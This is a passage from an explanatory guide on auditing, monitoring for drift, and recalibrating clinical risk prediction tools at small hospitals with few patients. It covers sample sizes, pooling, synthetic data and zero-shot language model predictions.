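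Running the tool on last year's records is much faster than running it live, but those records contain information that nobody had at the time, such as a diagnosis code that a clerk added after discharge. PROBAST+AI includes a question about this problem. A hospital can use old records for most of the audit and run the tool live for a month, to check that the live scores match the ones it later calculates from the same patients' records.

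Staff should choose a few groups to compare before seeing the results, such as patients who live more than an hour away and patients transferred from elsewhere. An auditor who compares ten groups that do not really differ has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Liu and colleagues therefore treat results for small groups as leads to confirm in a larger sample.

### What 905 patients can show

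Small validation studies can be badly misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a covid-19 model they assumed was perfectly calibrated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the calibration curves' estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 0% to 30%.

The simplest measure of calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio. The sample it needs follows from how much a count varies by chance. If n patients each have a risk p, the average number of events is n × p, and its standard deviation is the square root of n × p × (1 − p). Dividing the second by the first gives the typical error as a proportion of the count, which is also approximately the standard error (SE) of the logarithm of the ratio:

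SE = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)], so n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard error of 0.051, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.10 when the true ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 1. If 10% of patients have the outcome, this requires 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.051²), or about 3,460 patients, of whom 346 have the outcome. A hospital willing to accept an interval of 0.71 to 1.41 needs only 294 patients, about 29 of them with the outcome.

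The calibration slope often requires more. The ratio depends only on totals, but the slope depends on whether outcomes rise as fast as predictions do from low-risk to high-risk patients. If nearly all patients have similar predictions, there is little to compare. For a well-calibrated tool, the formula that Riley and colleagues give can be rewritten as:

n = 1 / (SE² × A × S)

Here A is the average of p × (1 − p) across patients, and S is the variance of the log-odds of their predicted risks, with each patient weighted by p × (1 − p). For a model of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, A was 0.129 and S was 1.24. For a standard error of 0.051, estimating the slope requires about 2,400 patients, and estimating the ratio requires about 1,360, given that 22% of patients had a clot.

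The difference grows when patients have similar predicted risks. Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome and the log-odds of their predicted risks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a C-statistic of about 0.75. Estimating the calibration slope then requires about 5,800 patients. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it requires about 18,000. A small clinic that sends its sickest patients elsewhere may therefore need more data than a city hospital does. Rare outcomes also increase the number of patients required. For a model of mechanical heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients, Riley and colleagues calculated that a study would need at least 9,835.

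Under older rules of thumb, a validation study needs 100 or 200 patients with the outcome. In the covid-19 example from 2024, calibration curves from studies with 100 outcomes differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) extends the sample size formulas so that researchers can enter a range of plausible values from earlier studies instead of a single guess.

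A hospital can also use the same formulas in reverse, to find out what it can learn from the patients it has. Suppose a rural hospital has 905 patients in a year and about 90 of them (10%) have the outcome. The intervals for the slope and C-statistic assume the wider spread of predictions described above.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
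| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| C-statistic | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Specificity | 80% | 77% to 83% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Difference in sensitivity between two equal halves | 0 points | −20 to +20 points |

Specificity is fairly precise because it depends on the 815 patients without the outcome, so even a small hospital can measure how many healthy people in each group the tool sends on needless journeys. Sensitivity depends on only 90 patients, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the margin for a difference between two groups is twice that. If the true sensitivities were 66% and 57%, a nine-point gap like the one between Americans with standard and delayed care, an audit of this size would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

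*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the sample size needed to detect such gaps, including when one group is smaller than the other. By a standard calculation, an audit needs about 455 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point gap. At this hospital's rate, collecting them would take ten years.

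Uneven groups widen the margin of error. If a fifth of the patients live far away, only about 18 of them have the outcome, and the margin for the difference between the groups is about 25 points. Adding city patients hardly narrows it, because even with an unlimited number of them, the 18 distant patients alone would leave a margin of 23 points.

### Pooling and borrowing

Five similar hospitals that pool their results would have about 4,500 patients and 450 outcomes. The margin of error for sensitivity falls from 10 percentage points to 4.5, and the margin for a difference between two equal groups falls from 20 points to 9. The hospitals can do this without sharing patients' records if each sends four counts per group: ill patients flagged, ill patients not flagged, healthy patients flagged and healthy patients not flagged. They need to use the same threshold and the same definition of the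 outcome. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what studies of prediction models should report, and following it makes it easier to tell whether two hospitals' results are comparable.

Pooling assumes that the tool makes roughly the same errors at every hospital. If its sensitivity is 64% at four hospitals and 44% at the fifth, the pooled figure of 60% hides the fifth hospital's lower sensitivity. Staff should therefore look at each hospital's result before combining them, although with 90 outcomes each, only large differences will be clear. Collins and colleagues recommend a related check for developers who have data from many hospitals: leave out one hospital at a time and test the model there.

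A hospital with no partners can pool several years of its own data. Five years of data give the same precision as one year from five similar hospitals, but only if patients, treatment and record-keeping have stayed much the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe models that were built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict kidney injury. By 2012, the share of patients with the injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated risk, while the C-statistic stayed near 0.75. If a tool's observed-to-expected ratio drifts steadily from 1.0 to 0.8 over five years, the pooled ratio will be about 0.9, which understates the current error by half.

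Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information in a different way. They start from an identity:

group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

A site can calculate rural patients' miss rate from the tool's overall miss rate and the rural shares of all cases and of missed cases. If the tool misses 40% of cases overall, and rural patients make up 10% of all cases but 15% of missed ones, their miss rate is 60%. Counting rural patients to get these shares would be no more precise than calculating their miss rate directly. Statistical models can instead estimate the shares from everyone's medical characteristics, so that data from patients outside the group also contribute. Records from other sources can also help by showing which characteristics are common in the group, even if they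 contain no scores or outcomes.

The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This is a strong assumption for rural patients. If long journeys make people sicker in ways the records do not capture, the assumption fails in the situation an auditor wants to detect. Wastvedt and colleagues report simulations in which their estimates performed well even when the assumption was false, but nobody has shown that they would do so when distance is the reason it is false.

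One test of the method used a model that had helped a large health system in the US Midwest decide which covid-19 patients to transfer to a special hospital. About 55 of the 3,649 patients in the test (1.5%) were American Indian or Alaska Native. The older method estimated a miss rate of 100% for this group and could not produce an interval. The new method's estimate was more believable, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. Results improved much more for Black patients, who made up 13.9% of the test group. The 8,449 outside records contributed almost nothing, because they were so unlike the covid-19 patients that the method gave them a weight of only 0.4%.

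### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all groups together and pulls the results of small groups towards the overall average, with a stronger pull for smaller groups. Suppose the tool catches 60% of ill patients overall but only 8 of the 18 (44%) who live far away. The model would move the 44% towards 60%, by an amount that depends on how much variation between groups it allows for.

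| Typical true difference between groups | Estimated sensitivity for distant patients |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 57.5% |
| 15 points | 50% |
| No pull towards the average | 44% |

An analyst can estimate from the data how much groups typically differ when there are many groups, but largely has to assume it when there are only two or three. Here, that assumption determines whether the problem appears minor or serious. The method gives smaller errors on average across many groups, but it will understate the problem for a group that truly is unusual.

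*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) also shares information between groups, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This is encouraging for small hospitals, but 25 observations may include only two or three patients with the outcome, so an estimate of sensitivity would still depend mainly on the model's assumptions.

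The bootstrap, a common way to calculate uncertainty, can understate it in small groups. The method repeatedly draws new samples from the existing patients and records how much the result changes. If a tool caught all five ill patients in a group, every new sample would show a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval would have no width. An exact calculation shows that the true sensitivity could be as low as 48%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples and uses Bayesian estimates instead.

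### Reading the missed cases

At the hospital with 905 patients, a tool with a sensitivity of 60% would miss about 36 ill people. A clinician who spent ten minutes on each of their records could read them all in about six hours, and could also read some correctly flagged cases for comparison. This review will not give a reliable error rate, but it may show why the tool fails.

In the hip-fracture audit, for example, the auditor examined the software's errors and noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those of people with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The auditor then went back through the X-rays and labeled every hip with such an abnormality. The software was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall. Comparing results by age or sex would not have revealed this, because the data had no label for these abnormalities until the auditor added one.

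At a rural hospital, the reviewer might find that many of the patients the tool missed arrived at night, had no blood results, or had been transferred after treatment at another hospital. Each finding suggests a different remedy and a count to confirm it. If 12 of 36 missed patients had no blood results, the reviewer would next count how many correctly flagged patients also lacked them. If few did, the missing results probably help explain the misses.

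Case review depends on the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who expects to find problems with distance will tend to find them. Adding a second reviewer who does not know where the patients live partly protects against this bias. The review also covers only missed cases that somebody later diagnosed. To find undiagnosed cases, staff would need to contact a random sample of patients whom the tool did not flag.

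### Use, adjust or reject

Staff should set minimum standards before they see the results, because they may be tempted to lower them afterwards. For example, a hospital might require a tool to catch at least half of the ill patients in every group. An audit with few patients can reveal a serious failure, but it cannot prove that the tool is fair.

| Caught, of 18 ill patients who live far away | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity | Conclusion |
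|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% to 41% | Fails the standard |
| 10 | 31% to 78% | Unclear |

There may still be a gap even if the result is unclear. The hospital could continue the silent run, or it could use the tool only to offer extra help and have a nurse review every distant patient regardless of score. Liu and colleagues list similar options, including adding human oversight, excluding patients for whom the tool works badly, and withdrawing the tool. They warn that excluding a group can create a two-tier service. Excluded patients may get less care than before if the nurse is too busy to review them.

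A developer can also retrain the model or adjust its threshold. Most small hospitals cannot change a commercial model, although some can choose their own threshold.

Documented cases of an audit changing a tool already in use are hard to find. The closest is the cost-based algorithm, but the published study ends before the planned new label was used in patient care. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* promises examples of organisations fixing flawed algorithms. The hip-fracture audit took place before the software was in clinical use, according to The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022). The audit found that sensitivity dropped at the developers' chosen threshold, a problem that is much easier to fix at that stage. Wastvedt and colleagues analysed the covid-19 model too late to help the patients it had scored.

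### Watching for drift when events are rare

A tool that passes an audit can become inaccurate later as patients, treatments and records change. Staff can monitor this by keeping a running total of observed outcomes minus expected ones. At the hospital with 905 patients a year, the total will usually be within 18 of zero after 12 months if the tool is still accurate. If the true risk falls by 20%, the total will reach about −18, so after a full year the hospital has only a 50% chance of noticing. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, the same change would take more than ten years to detect.

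Changes in the inputs appear much sooner because every patient adds data on them. If a tool normally flags 26% of patients, it should flag between about 12 and 27 in a month with 75 patients. If it flags 35, something has probably changed, such as a laboratory's units or the way nurses record breathing rates. Staff can track the share of missing values and the average predicted risk in the same way, separately for nearby and distant patients.

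These checks cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a hospital could detect EuroSCORE's growing overestimate of deaths only by counting deaths. Hospitals where the outcome is rare can combine their running totals, or track a more common event that tends to accompany it, such as urgent transfers. The second option works only if the two events keep rising and falling together.

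A tool that helps prevent readmissions can appear to have drifted. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a tool leads to effective treatment, some of the predicted events will not happen. Suppose the tool predicts 90 readmissions and follow-up calls prevent 18 of them. The observed-to-expected ratio falls to 0.8, as it would if the tool had begun to overestimate risk. If staff responded by lowering everyone's predicted risk, some patients would no longer get the calls that had kept them at home. The hospital has to record who received a call to distinguish prevention from drift. If the ratio has fallen equally among patients who received no call, that points to drift.

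A yearly audit is a reasonable default for a small hospital, since a shorter interval adds too few outcomes to change the results. Staff should audit sooner if the developer releases a new version, the hospital changes its laboratory or record system, or a nearby hospital closes and sends it new patients. Liu and colleagues also recommend "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which staff immediately stop using the tool. With few outcomes, chance alone could trigger a hard stop based on sensitivity, so a small hospital might base it on something it can measure quickly, such as the share of patients for whom the tool has no blood results.

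## How is a tool recalibrated, and what if local data are too few?

If an audit shows that a tool's predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate the tool instead of building a new one. Recalibration can change anything from one number to nearly the whole model. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error but need data from more patients, so a small hospital often has to choose between a simple correction that may leave some errors and a larger one that is unreliable.

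### From one number to a new model

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to update a logistic regression, a model that adds up a patient's weighted characteristics to give the log-odds of the outcome. In the table, Z is the log-odds that the original tool predicts, x₁ and x₂ are characteristics such as age, and staff estimate a and the b's from local patients' data. The last row is for building a new model rather than updating the original.

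| Change | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | a + Z | 1 |
| Refit the intercept and slope | a + b × Z | 2 |
| Re-estimate the coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … | One per characteristic, plus a |
| Rebuild | New characteristics or a new type of model | Often many more |

Suppose a tool predicts an average risk of 10%, but 16% of local patients have the outcome. The predicted odds are 0.111 (0.10/0.90) and the observed odds are 0.190 (0.16/0.84). To shift the intercept, the hospital multiplies every patient's odds by 0.190/0.111, or about 1.71, which is the same as adding 0.54 to the log-odds. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.43, which is a risk of 30%.

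*Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) shows that this shortcut corrects too little whenever patients differ in risk. Suppose the 10% average comes from 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% and 20% with a risk of 30%. Multiplying the odds by 1.71 gives them risks of 8.3% and 42%, which average 15.1%, still short of 16%. The correct factor is about 1.86, which turns a 20% risk into 32%. In a test on 571 patients with chronic lung disease, the shortcut gave a factor of 0.403 when the correct one was 0.358.

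A hospital with individual records can avoid the error by fitting a logistic regression that fixes the weight of Z at 1 and estimates only the intercept. A hospital with only averages can use a formula from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, but it also needs the variance of the predicted risks.

Refitting the slope as well as the intercept corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. A slope below 1 pulls high and low risks towards the middle, while changing the intercept moves all risks in the same direction.

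| Original risk | Intercept shifted (a = 0.54) | Slope changed (a = 0, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 60% | 72% | 57% |

Both methods use only the tool's output, so a hospital can apply them to a commercial model whose formula is secret, as long as the model outputs a risk. Re-estimating the coefficients requires the formula's inputs, but it is useful when a characteristic has a different meaning locally. For example, researchers following a protocol record every case of prostate cancer in a patient's family, but busy clinicians may record only the striking ones. A recorded family history then indicates a higher risk in clinic data than in research data.

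### Choosing how much to change

Vergouwe and colleagues propose a procedure that requires a hospital to justify each extra number it estimates. Software fits the different versions of the tool to data from local patients and runs up to three statistical tests.

1. If re-estimated coefficients do not fit significantly better than the original model, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, if they do not fit significantly better than a shifted intercept, shift the intercept.
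3. Otherwise, if they do not fit significantly better than a refitted intercept and slope, refit those two numbers. If they do, use the re-estimated coefficients.

One test case was a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers used 409 patients from ordinary clinical practice, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer. The procedure selected an intercept shift of 2.58. Re-estimating all seven coefficients would have fitted these men too closely, giving an expected calibration slope in new patients of 0.86, or 0.76 with only the first 100 men.

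A shift of 2.58 multiplies the odds by about 13, but comparing the two rates, 20% and 49%, would suggest a factor of only about 4. A hospital should therefore compare its outcome rate with the tool's average prediction for its own patients, not with the rate in the original study. In a second case, a model of death after brain injury, the death rate was 24% in the original patients and 34% in the new ones, but the average prediction was almost exactly right because the model's inputs already accounted for the difference. Adjusting the model to reflect the higher death rate would have made its predictions too high.

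With few patients, the tests often cannot detect that a model needs changing. For a model of serious infection in feverish children, the procedure re-estimated the coefficients when given all 2,019 children, but kept the original model 65% of the time in small samples. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that the procedure never did better than simple recalibration for repeated updates, and often needed much more data. Most small hospitals can realistically choose only between shifting the intercept and refitting two numbers.

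Even an intercept shift, which requires estimating only one number, is uncertain. At the hospital in the previous section, with 905 patients and about 90 outcomes, the shift has a standard error of about 0.12. A patient whose true risk is 20% could get an estimate from 17% to 24%. On average, the shift still helps if the tool's true error is larger than the error in estimating it, which here means that its predicted total is wrong by more than about 10%. If the tool predicts 90 outcomes and the long-run average is 93, the shift would, on average, make its predictions worse.

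### Finding the cause before adjusting

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) objects to adjusting a model before asking why it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a model of cancer recurrence from hospital A predicts poorly at hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. A version recalibrated at B will be worse almost everywhere else if B's method is unusual, and will soon be worse at B too if B is about to adopt A's method.

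Knowing why a tool errs can also help hospitals that have no data. In the prostate example, men who go to a clinic usually have a reason to go, so their cancers are more often aggressive than those found by screening. Other screening programmes can expect the tool to err in the same direction.

The remedy depends on the cause, and in several cases it leaves the model unchanged.

| What the audit finds | What to do |
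|---|---|
| The laboratory reports a test in different units | Convert the units |
| Patients return to other hospitals, which the records miss | Correct the label |
| Patients are sicker in ways the tool does not measure | Shift the intercept |
| Staff record a characteristic differently | Change the recording or re-estimate its coefficient |
| Follow-up calls prevent some of the predicted events | Keep the predictions |

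Swaminathan and colleagues criticise several studies that recalibrated the Framingham heart-risk score, including one for Indigenous Australians, without discussing why the score was wrong. The criticism is fair, but when a score predicts less than half the true risk, as it did in the remote Aboriginal communities described earlier, people who need preventive drugs go without them until it is corrected. A clinic that trusts its outcome data can adjust the score now and keep looking for the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves accept that finding every cause takes expertise and data that may not be available, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

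Recalibration reproduces errors in the outcome data, so the clinic has to be able to trust those data. In the earlier diabetes example, 10% of an underserved group developed the disease but clinicians diagnosed only 6%. Suppose a tool correctly predicts an average risk of 10% for this group. Recalibrating it to the records would multiply the predicted odds by 0.57, which would lower a correct prediction of 15% to 9%. A clinic that calls people whose predicted risk is at least 10% would then no longer call that person.

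Recalibrating every patient's risk in the same way cannot improve a poor ranking. An intercept shift, or Platt scaling with a positive slope, keeps patients in the same order, so the C-statistic does not change. A nurse who visits the 60 patients at highest predicted risk would visit the same 60 after recalibration. The list changes only if the hospital uses separate adjustments for different groups, such as nearby and distant patients, or changes the model itself.

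### Two small hospitals in Tennessee

Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, tested whether small hospitals have enough patients to recalibrate a tool they already use. They studied LACE+, an extended version of the LACE readmission score, at an urban academic hospital and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural communities, all in one Middle Tennessee network. They collected data on predictions and unplanned readmissions from August 2021 to December 2024 and used a standard guideline to calculate how many patients each hospital needed.

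| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban academic | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| Larger satellite | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Smaller satellite | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

The available numbers match the averages for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the 2021 data cover only five months. Combining all the years through 2024 would give the larger satellite 14,235 patients, close to its target, and the smaller one 4,299, less than a third of what it needed.

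The guideline is also demanding. It comes from Riley and colleagues' work on validation studies and calls for enough patients to measure calibration precisely. A hospital can improve a badly calibrated tool with far fewer patients, though it may not be able to show how good the improved version is.

Brown and colleagues compared four calibrators, which are formulas that convert the tool's output into an adjusted risk. They fitted each one with Platt scaling on a year's data and tested it on later data.

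| Patients used to fit the calibrator | Result at the satellites |
|---|---|
| The main hospital's | Worse calibration than at the main hospital |
| All three hospitals' together | Nearly the same as the main hospital's calibrator |
| Each satellite's own | Closer to ideal on average, but more variable |
| Each satellite's own, copied at random to reach the target | Good at the larger satellite, no similar improvement at the smaller |

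Pooling failed because the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the patients each year, so the pooled calibrator was fitted mostly to that hospital's patients. The satellites did not get a well-calibrated tool just by belonging to a large network.

The study has only three hospitals and three pairs of years, so the difference between the two satellites could be chance. LACE+ estimates the risk of death or unplanned readmission, but the researchers counted only readmissions. A patient who dies without being readmitted is therefore recorded as having no event, and recalibration lowers the predicted risk of similar patients. The C-statistic of 0.56 at the smaller satellite may be a bigger problem, because even with perfect calibration the tool would barely separate patients who return from those who do not.

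### Copied patients and synthetic patients

Copying patient records adds no information. Platt scaling picks the intercept and slope that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the smaller satellite copies each of its 905 records 17 times, the evidence for every intercept and slope pair grows by the same factor, so the same pair still fits best. But the software will report a margin of error about a quarter of its true size, because it treats the copies as over 15,000 independent patients. Copying records at random is slightly worse, because by chance it gives some patients more weight than others.

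The apparent benefit at the larger satellite needs another explanation. Some software adds a fixed penalty that pulls the slope towards zero, and extra rows weaken its effect. If that happened here, turning the penalty off would have worked as well as copying rows.

Synthetic data generation goes further by creating artificial patients who resemble the real ones. Brown and colleagues tested it in a simulation with records from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals. They merged hospitals of similar size within each region, trained a model of death in intensive care at the largest site, and recalibrated it at three smaller ones. They used 2014 patients for fitting and 2015 patients for testing. Their measure was the distance between the calibration results and the ideal:

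distance = √[intercept² + (slope − 1)²]

Lower values are better. The table includes the four smaller sites in the South and Northeast that had too few patients. Its last column gives the best result from the three synthetic methods in the article's main results. For these methods, the researchers trained a generator on patients from every site, then used it to generate synthetic patients for one site.

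| Site | Own patients | All sites pooled | Own patients, copied | Best synthetic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, smallest | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Northeast, site 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Northeast, site 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Northeast, site 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

According to the article's abstract, synthetic data from deep learning, which uses large neural networks, improved calibration most, but these figures do not support that. At the southern site, the pooled calibrator was much better than synthetic data, and at the northeastern sites, calibrating on the hospitals' own patients worked as well or better. The copied patients gave almost the same results as the originals, as expected from the argument about copying. The article's supplement includes further strategies, and the researchers say that one of them, an equal mix of synthetic and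 copied patients, worked best at the third northeastern site.

The southern site had 3,242 patients in 2014, more than any of the three northeastern sites, yet its own data gave the worst result of the four. The number of patients there rose to 5,840 in 2015, so the patients or the contributing hospitals may have changed between the two years. Synthetic patients modelled on 2014 data could not correct for such a change.

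A second version of the simulation chose four individual hospitals at random in each region and repeated the process. In the main results for the two regions, a synthetic method had the lowest distance in three of eight positions, by margins of 0.01 to 0.10 that could be due to chance. According to the article's text, one hospital in the South did best with its own data, but the table lists its distance as 0.84 with its own data and 0.62 with a synthetic method.

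A generator trained only on a hospital's own 905 patients cannot add information that is not in their records. It can smooth out chance patterns, but it can also exaggerate them. Training the generator on the whole network does add information, but it comes from other hospitals' patients, so the method is an indirect form of pooling.

Augmentation may be more useful for training a complex model than for fitting a two-number calibrator. *Augmenting small tabular health data* (Liu, 2025) reports that synthetic records raised the C-statistic by an average of 16% across seven small health datasets, more than copying existing records did. A later study by some of the same researchers, *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues), cut 13 datasets to 50 or 350 records. With the best model tested, TabPFN, which is pretrained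 on artificial tables, copying worked about as well as synthetic data. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger sample, but copies add no new patients, so it probably comes from how the training method responds to the number of rows. The two studies used different models, and Liu measured how well models rank patients by risk, which recalibration does not change.

Copying only the ill patients is a different technique and harms calibration. Developers use it to balance a dataset in which few people have the outcome. If 10% of patients are ill and a developer copies them until they make up half the data, the model learns odds that are nine times too high. A patient with a 10% risk then gets a prediction of about 50%. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested three balancing methods on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. None improved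 the C-statistic, and all three generally made the predicted risks less accurate.

### Borrowing from other hospitals

The simulation suggests that a small hospital should rely on a neighbour's calibrator only when that calibrator already works well for its own patients. In the Northeast, the main site's calibrator was far from ideal at the smaller sites (0.90 to 1.07), and one fitted to even a modest number of local patients was better. At the smallest southern site, the main site's calibrator was already good (0.20), and local fitting made it worse.

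Partial pooling makes this choice by degrees. It gives each hospital its own intercept shift but pulls that shift towards the network's average, as the hierarchical models in the previous section do with error rates:

hospital's shift = w × local estimate + (1 − w) × network average

w = T² / (T² + SE²)

Here T is the typical true difference between hospitals and SE is the standard error of the local estimate. Suppose the local estimate is 0.54, the network average is 0.10 and T is 0.2.

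| Local patients | Weight on local estimate (w) | A 20% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 32% | 24% |
| 905 | 74% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 29% |

Without pooling, all three hospitals would raise the 20% risk to 30%, and with the network average they would raise it to about 22%. The main hospital can't dominate that average if the analyst averages across hospitals instead of patients. Like the hierarchical models, partial pooling undercorrects the tool at a small hospital that is truly unusual, and it needs more than two or three hospitals to estimate T.

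A hospital with no outcome data can borrow an intercept. Debray (2013), in *A framework for developing implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models*, recommends fitting one model to many studies with a separate intercept for each, then using those intercepts to choose one for a new population. A rural hospital could take the intercept of the most similar rural hospital in the network. Analysts can test a borrowed intercept by leaving out one hospital at a time, as in the previous section.

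Hospitals that cannot share records can use federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its data and sends out only summaries. For Platt scaling, a central computer sends every hospital a trial intercept and slope. Each hospital uses them to adjust its predictions, then returns the sum of the differences between predicted and observed outcomes and the sum of those differences after each is multiplied by Z. The computer uses the totals across hospitals to improve the intercept and slope, and the process repeats until they stop changing.

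Federated learning produces the same calibrator as pooling the hospitals' records would. It protects privacy, but a large hospital can still dominate, so the separate intercepts remain necessary. Brown and colleagues mention federated learning as an option where privacy rules prevent sharing, but they did not test it. Every hospital needs working software and someone to maintain it, and sums from a hospital with very few patients can reveal something about individuals.

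### Borrowing from national disease rates

Where no hospital nearby records outcomes, developers can recalibrate from population statistics. The largest example is the World Health Organization's set of heart-risk charts for 21 world regions. Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019), in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, began with data on 376,177 people in 85 long-term studies, 66% of them in Europe and 23% in North America. They used these data to estimate how much each risk factor, such as smoking, multiplies the rate of heart attack and stroke. They assumed these multipliers hold everywhere and adjusted only the predicted level of risk for each region. To do this, they used estimates of disease rates and average risk factors by age and sex, so that predictions for each age group match the region's estimated rate.

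A 60-year-old man smokes, does not have diabetes, and has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol of 5 mmol/L. His ten-year risk is about 12% when calculated with the published multipliers and the original studies' level of risk. After recalibration, it ranges from 11% in Andean Latin America to 30% in central Asia. A clinic that treats people above 20% would give him drugs in central Asia but not in Andean Latin America.

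The regional statistics are weakest where the charts are most needed. Kaptoge and colleagues acknowledge that many countries have little or no data of their own, so the disease rates are partly modelled. The charts ranked people by risk reasonably well in 19 further studies covering 1.1 million people, with C-statistics from 0.685 to 0.833, but only one of these studies, from New Zealand, was nationally representative. For the 21 regions, the researchers checked calibration against the same disease estimates they had used to recalibrate. Good agreement there shows that the adjustment worked as intended, but not that the estimates are right. *Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* found that people with higher scores in a rural South Asian group also had more signs of early artery disease, which supports only the ranking.

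Some charts estimate cases from deaths, which more countries count than cases. *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score* describes a chart for Latin America and the Caribbean that estimates each country's heart attacks and strokes by dividing the death rate by the share of cases that are fatal. If 200 people per 100,000 die of them each year and 40% of cases are fatal, the estimate is 500 cases per 100,000. In a remote province where 80% of cases are fatal because hospitals are far away, the same 200 deaths would come from 250 cases, so a chart based on the 40% figure would overestimate cases by a factor of two. If many deaths in the province went unregistered, the chart could instead underestimate cases.

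Recalibrating to national rates cannot correct a difference between a country's rural and urban patients, because both groups get the same adjustment. A country with good registers could recalibrate by district, and Kaptoge and colleagues have published their code so that others can use new data.

A clinic without a laboratory faces a further problem with the WHO charts, because it has to use the version based on body mass index instead of cholesterol and diabetes. Among people whose risk is above 20% on the laboratory version, this version puts only about 65% of men and 35% of women above 20%, and it does worst in people with diabetes. However, it puts over 97% of the whole group above 10%, so a clinic could use it to choose whom to send for a blood test.

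### Can a language model do without local data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can estimate a patient's risk from a written or tabulated record without training on data from the patient's hospital. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction. If it worked well, a small hospital with too few patients to recalibrate a tool could skip that step.

On tabulated records, these language models did worse than models trained on plenty of local data but sometimes better than models trained on very little. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models with conventional ones. In predicting deaths at a Boston hospital, GPT-4o reached a C-statistic of 0.860, compared with 0.800 for the best conventional model trained on ten examples and 0.943 for one trained on the full dataset. Ten examples is so few that the result is weak evidence about a hospital with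 905 patients. With another prompt, GPT-4o's C-statistic was only 0.762. In predicting readmission, GPT-5 reached 0.657 from tabulated data and 0.863 from the written discharge summary. A hospital with good notes may therefore get more from a language model than a hospital with only codes and test results.

Other studies found larger gaps. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested five hospital prediction tasks. A small language model fine-tuned for the tasks averaged a C-statistic of 0.852, while the best zero-shot model, several hundred times larger, averaged 0.725. The larger model predicted deaths well (0.942) but reached only 0.60 to 0.71 on the other four tasks. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which used measurements taken at irregular times, GPT-5.1's area under the precision-recall curve was 7 points below a specialised model's on one dataset and 47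 points below on another. Newer language models have since appeared, so the gaps in how well models rank patients may have narrowed.

Calibration is the harder problem because a patient's record does not show how common the outcome is at the hospital. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that leading models gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients, but their predictions failed a calibration test in most cases. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found that predictions of death after a brain haemorrhage varied substantially with the wording of the prompt. A hospital that recalibrates such a model must therefore first settle on one prompt and one model version, since changing either later could undo the correction.

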